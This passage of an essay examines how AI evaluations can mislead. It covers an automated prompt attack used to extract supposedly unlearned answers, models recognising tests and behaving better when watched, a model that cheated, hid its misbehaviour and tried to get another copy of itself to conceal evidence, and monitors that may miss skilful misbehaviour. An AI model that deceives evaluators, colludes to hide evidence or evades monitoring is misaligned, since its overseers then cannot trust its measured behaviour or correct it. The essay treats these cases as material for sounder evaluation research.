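A low score also doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or still has it and doesn't reveal it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the answers in the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with automatically generated prompts. The attack extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500. This second test used only one question from each of two fields and one kind of attack, so a determined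 attacker might still succeed.

I think the objection is a reason to use proxy tasks carefully rather than avoid them, because a researcher with no task is even less likely to notice a mistake. The checks that exposed these problems all measured something other than the score the methods were meant to lower, and somebody had to decide to run them. Researchers who adopt a proxy task should therefore write a proxy record for it, including checks of this kind, before they start work.

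### Models that recognise a test

Developers also try to measure how often a model lies, breaks rules or otherwise acts against its users' wishes. They put the model in invented situations and count how often it misbehaves. The target is its behaviour in real use, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this awareness and repeated some of the tests, and the model misbehaved more often. Its original score had therefore reflected its awareness of the test as well as its conduct.

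A model's measured rate of misbehaviour can fall just because the model recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate will be 0.2 × 5 = 1 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 96 per cent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 per cent.

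The score with awareness suppressed isn't the true rate either, because changing a model's internal activity can disturb other things, including whatever normally keeps it from misbehaving. The researchers need to compare the change with random changes of the same strength, and even then they can't be sure they have removed all the awareness and nothing else.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid its misbehaviour, and in some incidents inside OpenAI it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal the evidence. METR found this partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch bad behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

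The warning is sound, but the reassurance seems weaker to me, because a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss the skilful kind. METR does show that a count of incidents means little by itself, since the count can fall because the model has improved or because it hides misbehaviour better. METR says that outsiders can't tell which from tests before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

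### What transcripts and field tests add

People found many of these faults by reading what the model had done. On one task in SWE-bench Verified, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 passed. Its written reasoning, which OpenAI published, mentions that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software and includes the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The transcript shows that the model had relied on its memory of how the software later changed, which can't be seen from the passing score.

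Reading transcripts takes fairly few resources and can be done before a release, but it depends on access. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, which most outsiders never see. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its answer, and developers who punish a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to stop writing that reasoning down. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training. As in any audit, the people reading the transcripts should choose at least some of them at random.

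Field tests measure what happens when people use a model for real work. In early 2025, METR found in a randomised trial that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Demirer and colleagues put that productivity loss at 19 per cent, while their own study found large gains in commits. Both findings can be true, because the trial covered earlier tools and a particular group of developers, and a developer can make more commits without finishing any given task sooner.

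The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. The laboratory trial's main result did not show whether the models had been unhelpful or the tasks had just been too hard. The chat logs helped explain that result. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest design task. The novices who used models asked for materials sooner than participants without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. They also rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

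Field tests are slow. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the models used in it were no longer the newest. People can use the logs to judge how far the result still applies. If a newer model no longer makes the mistakes that held those novices back, the trial's main result is poor evidence about that model.
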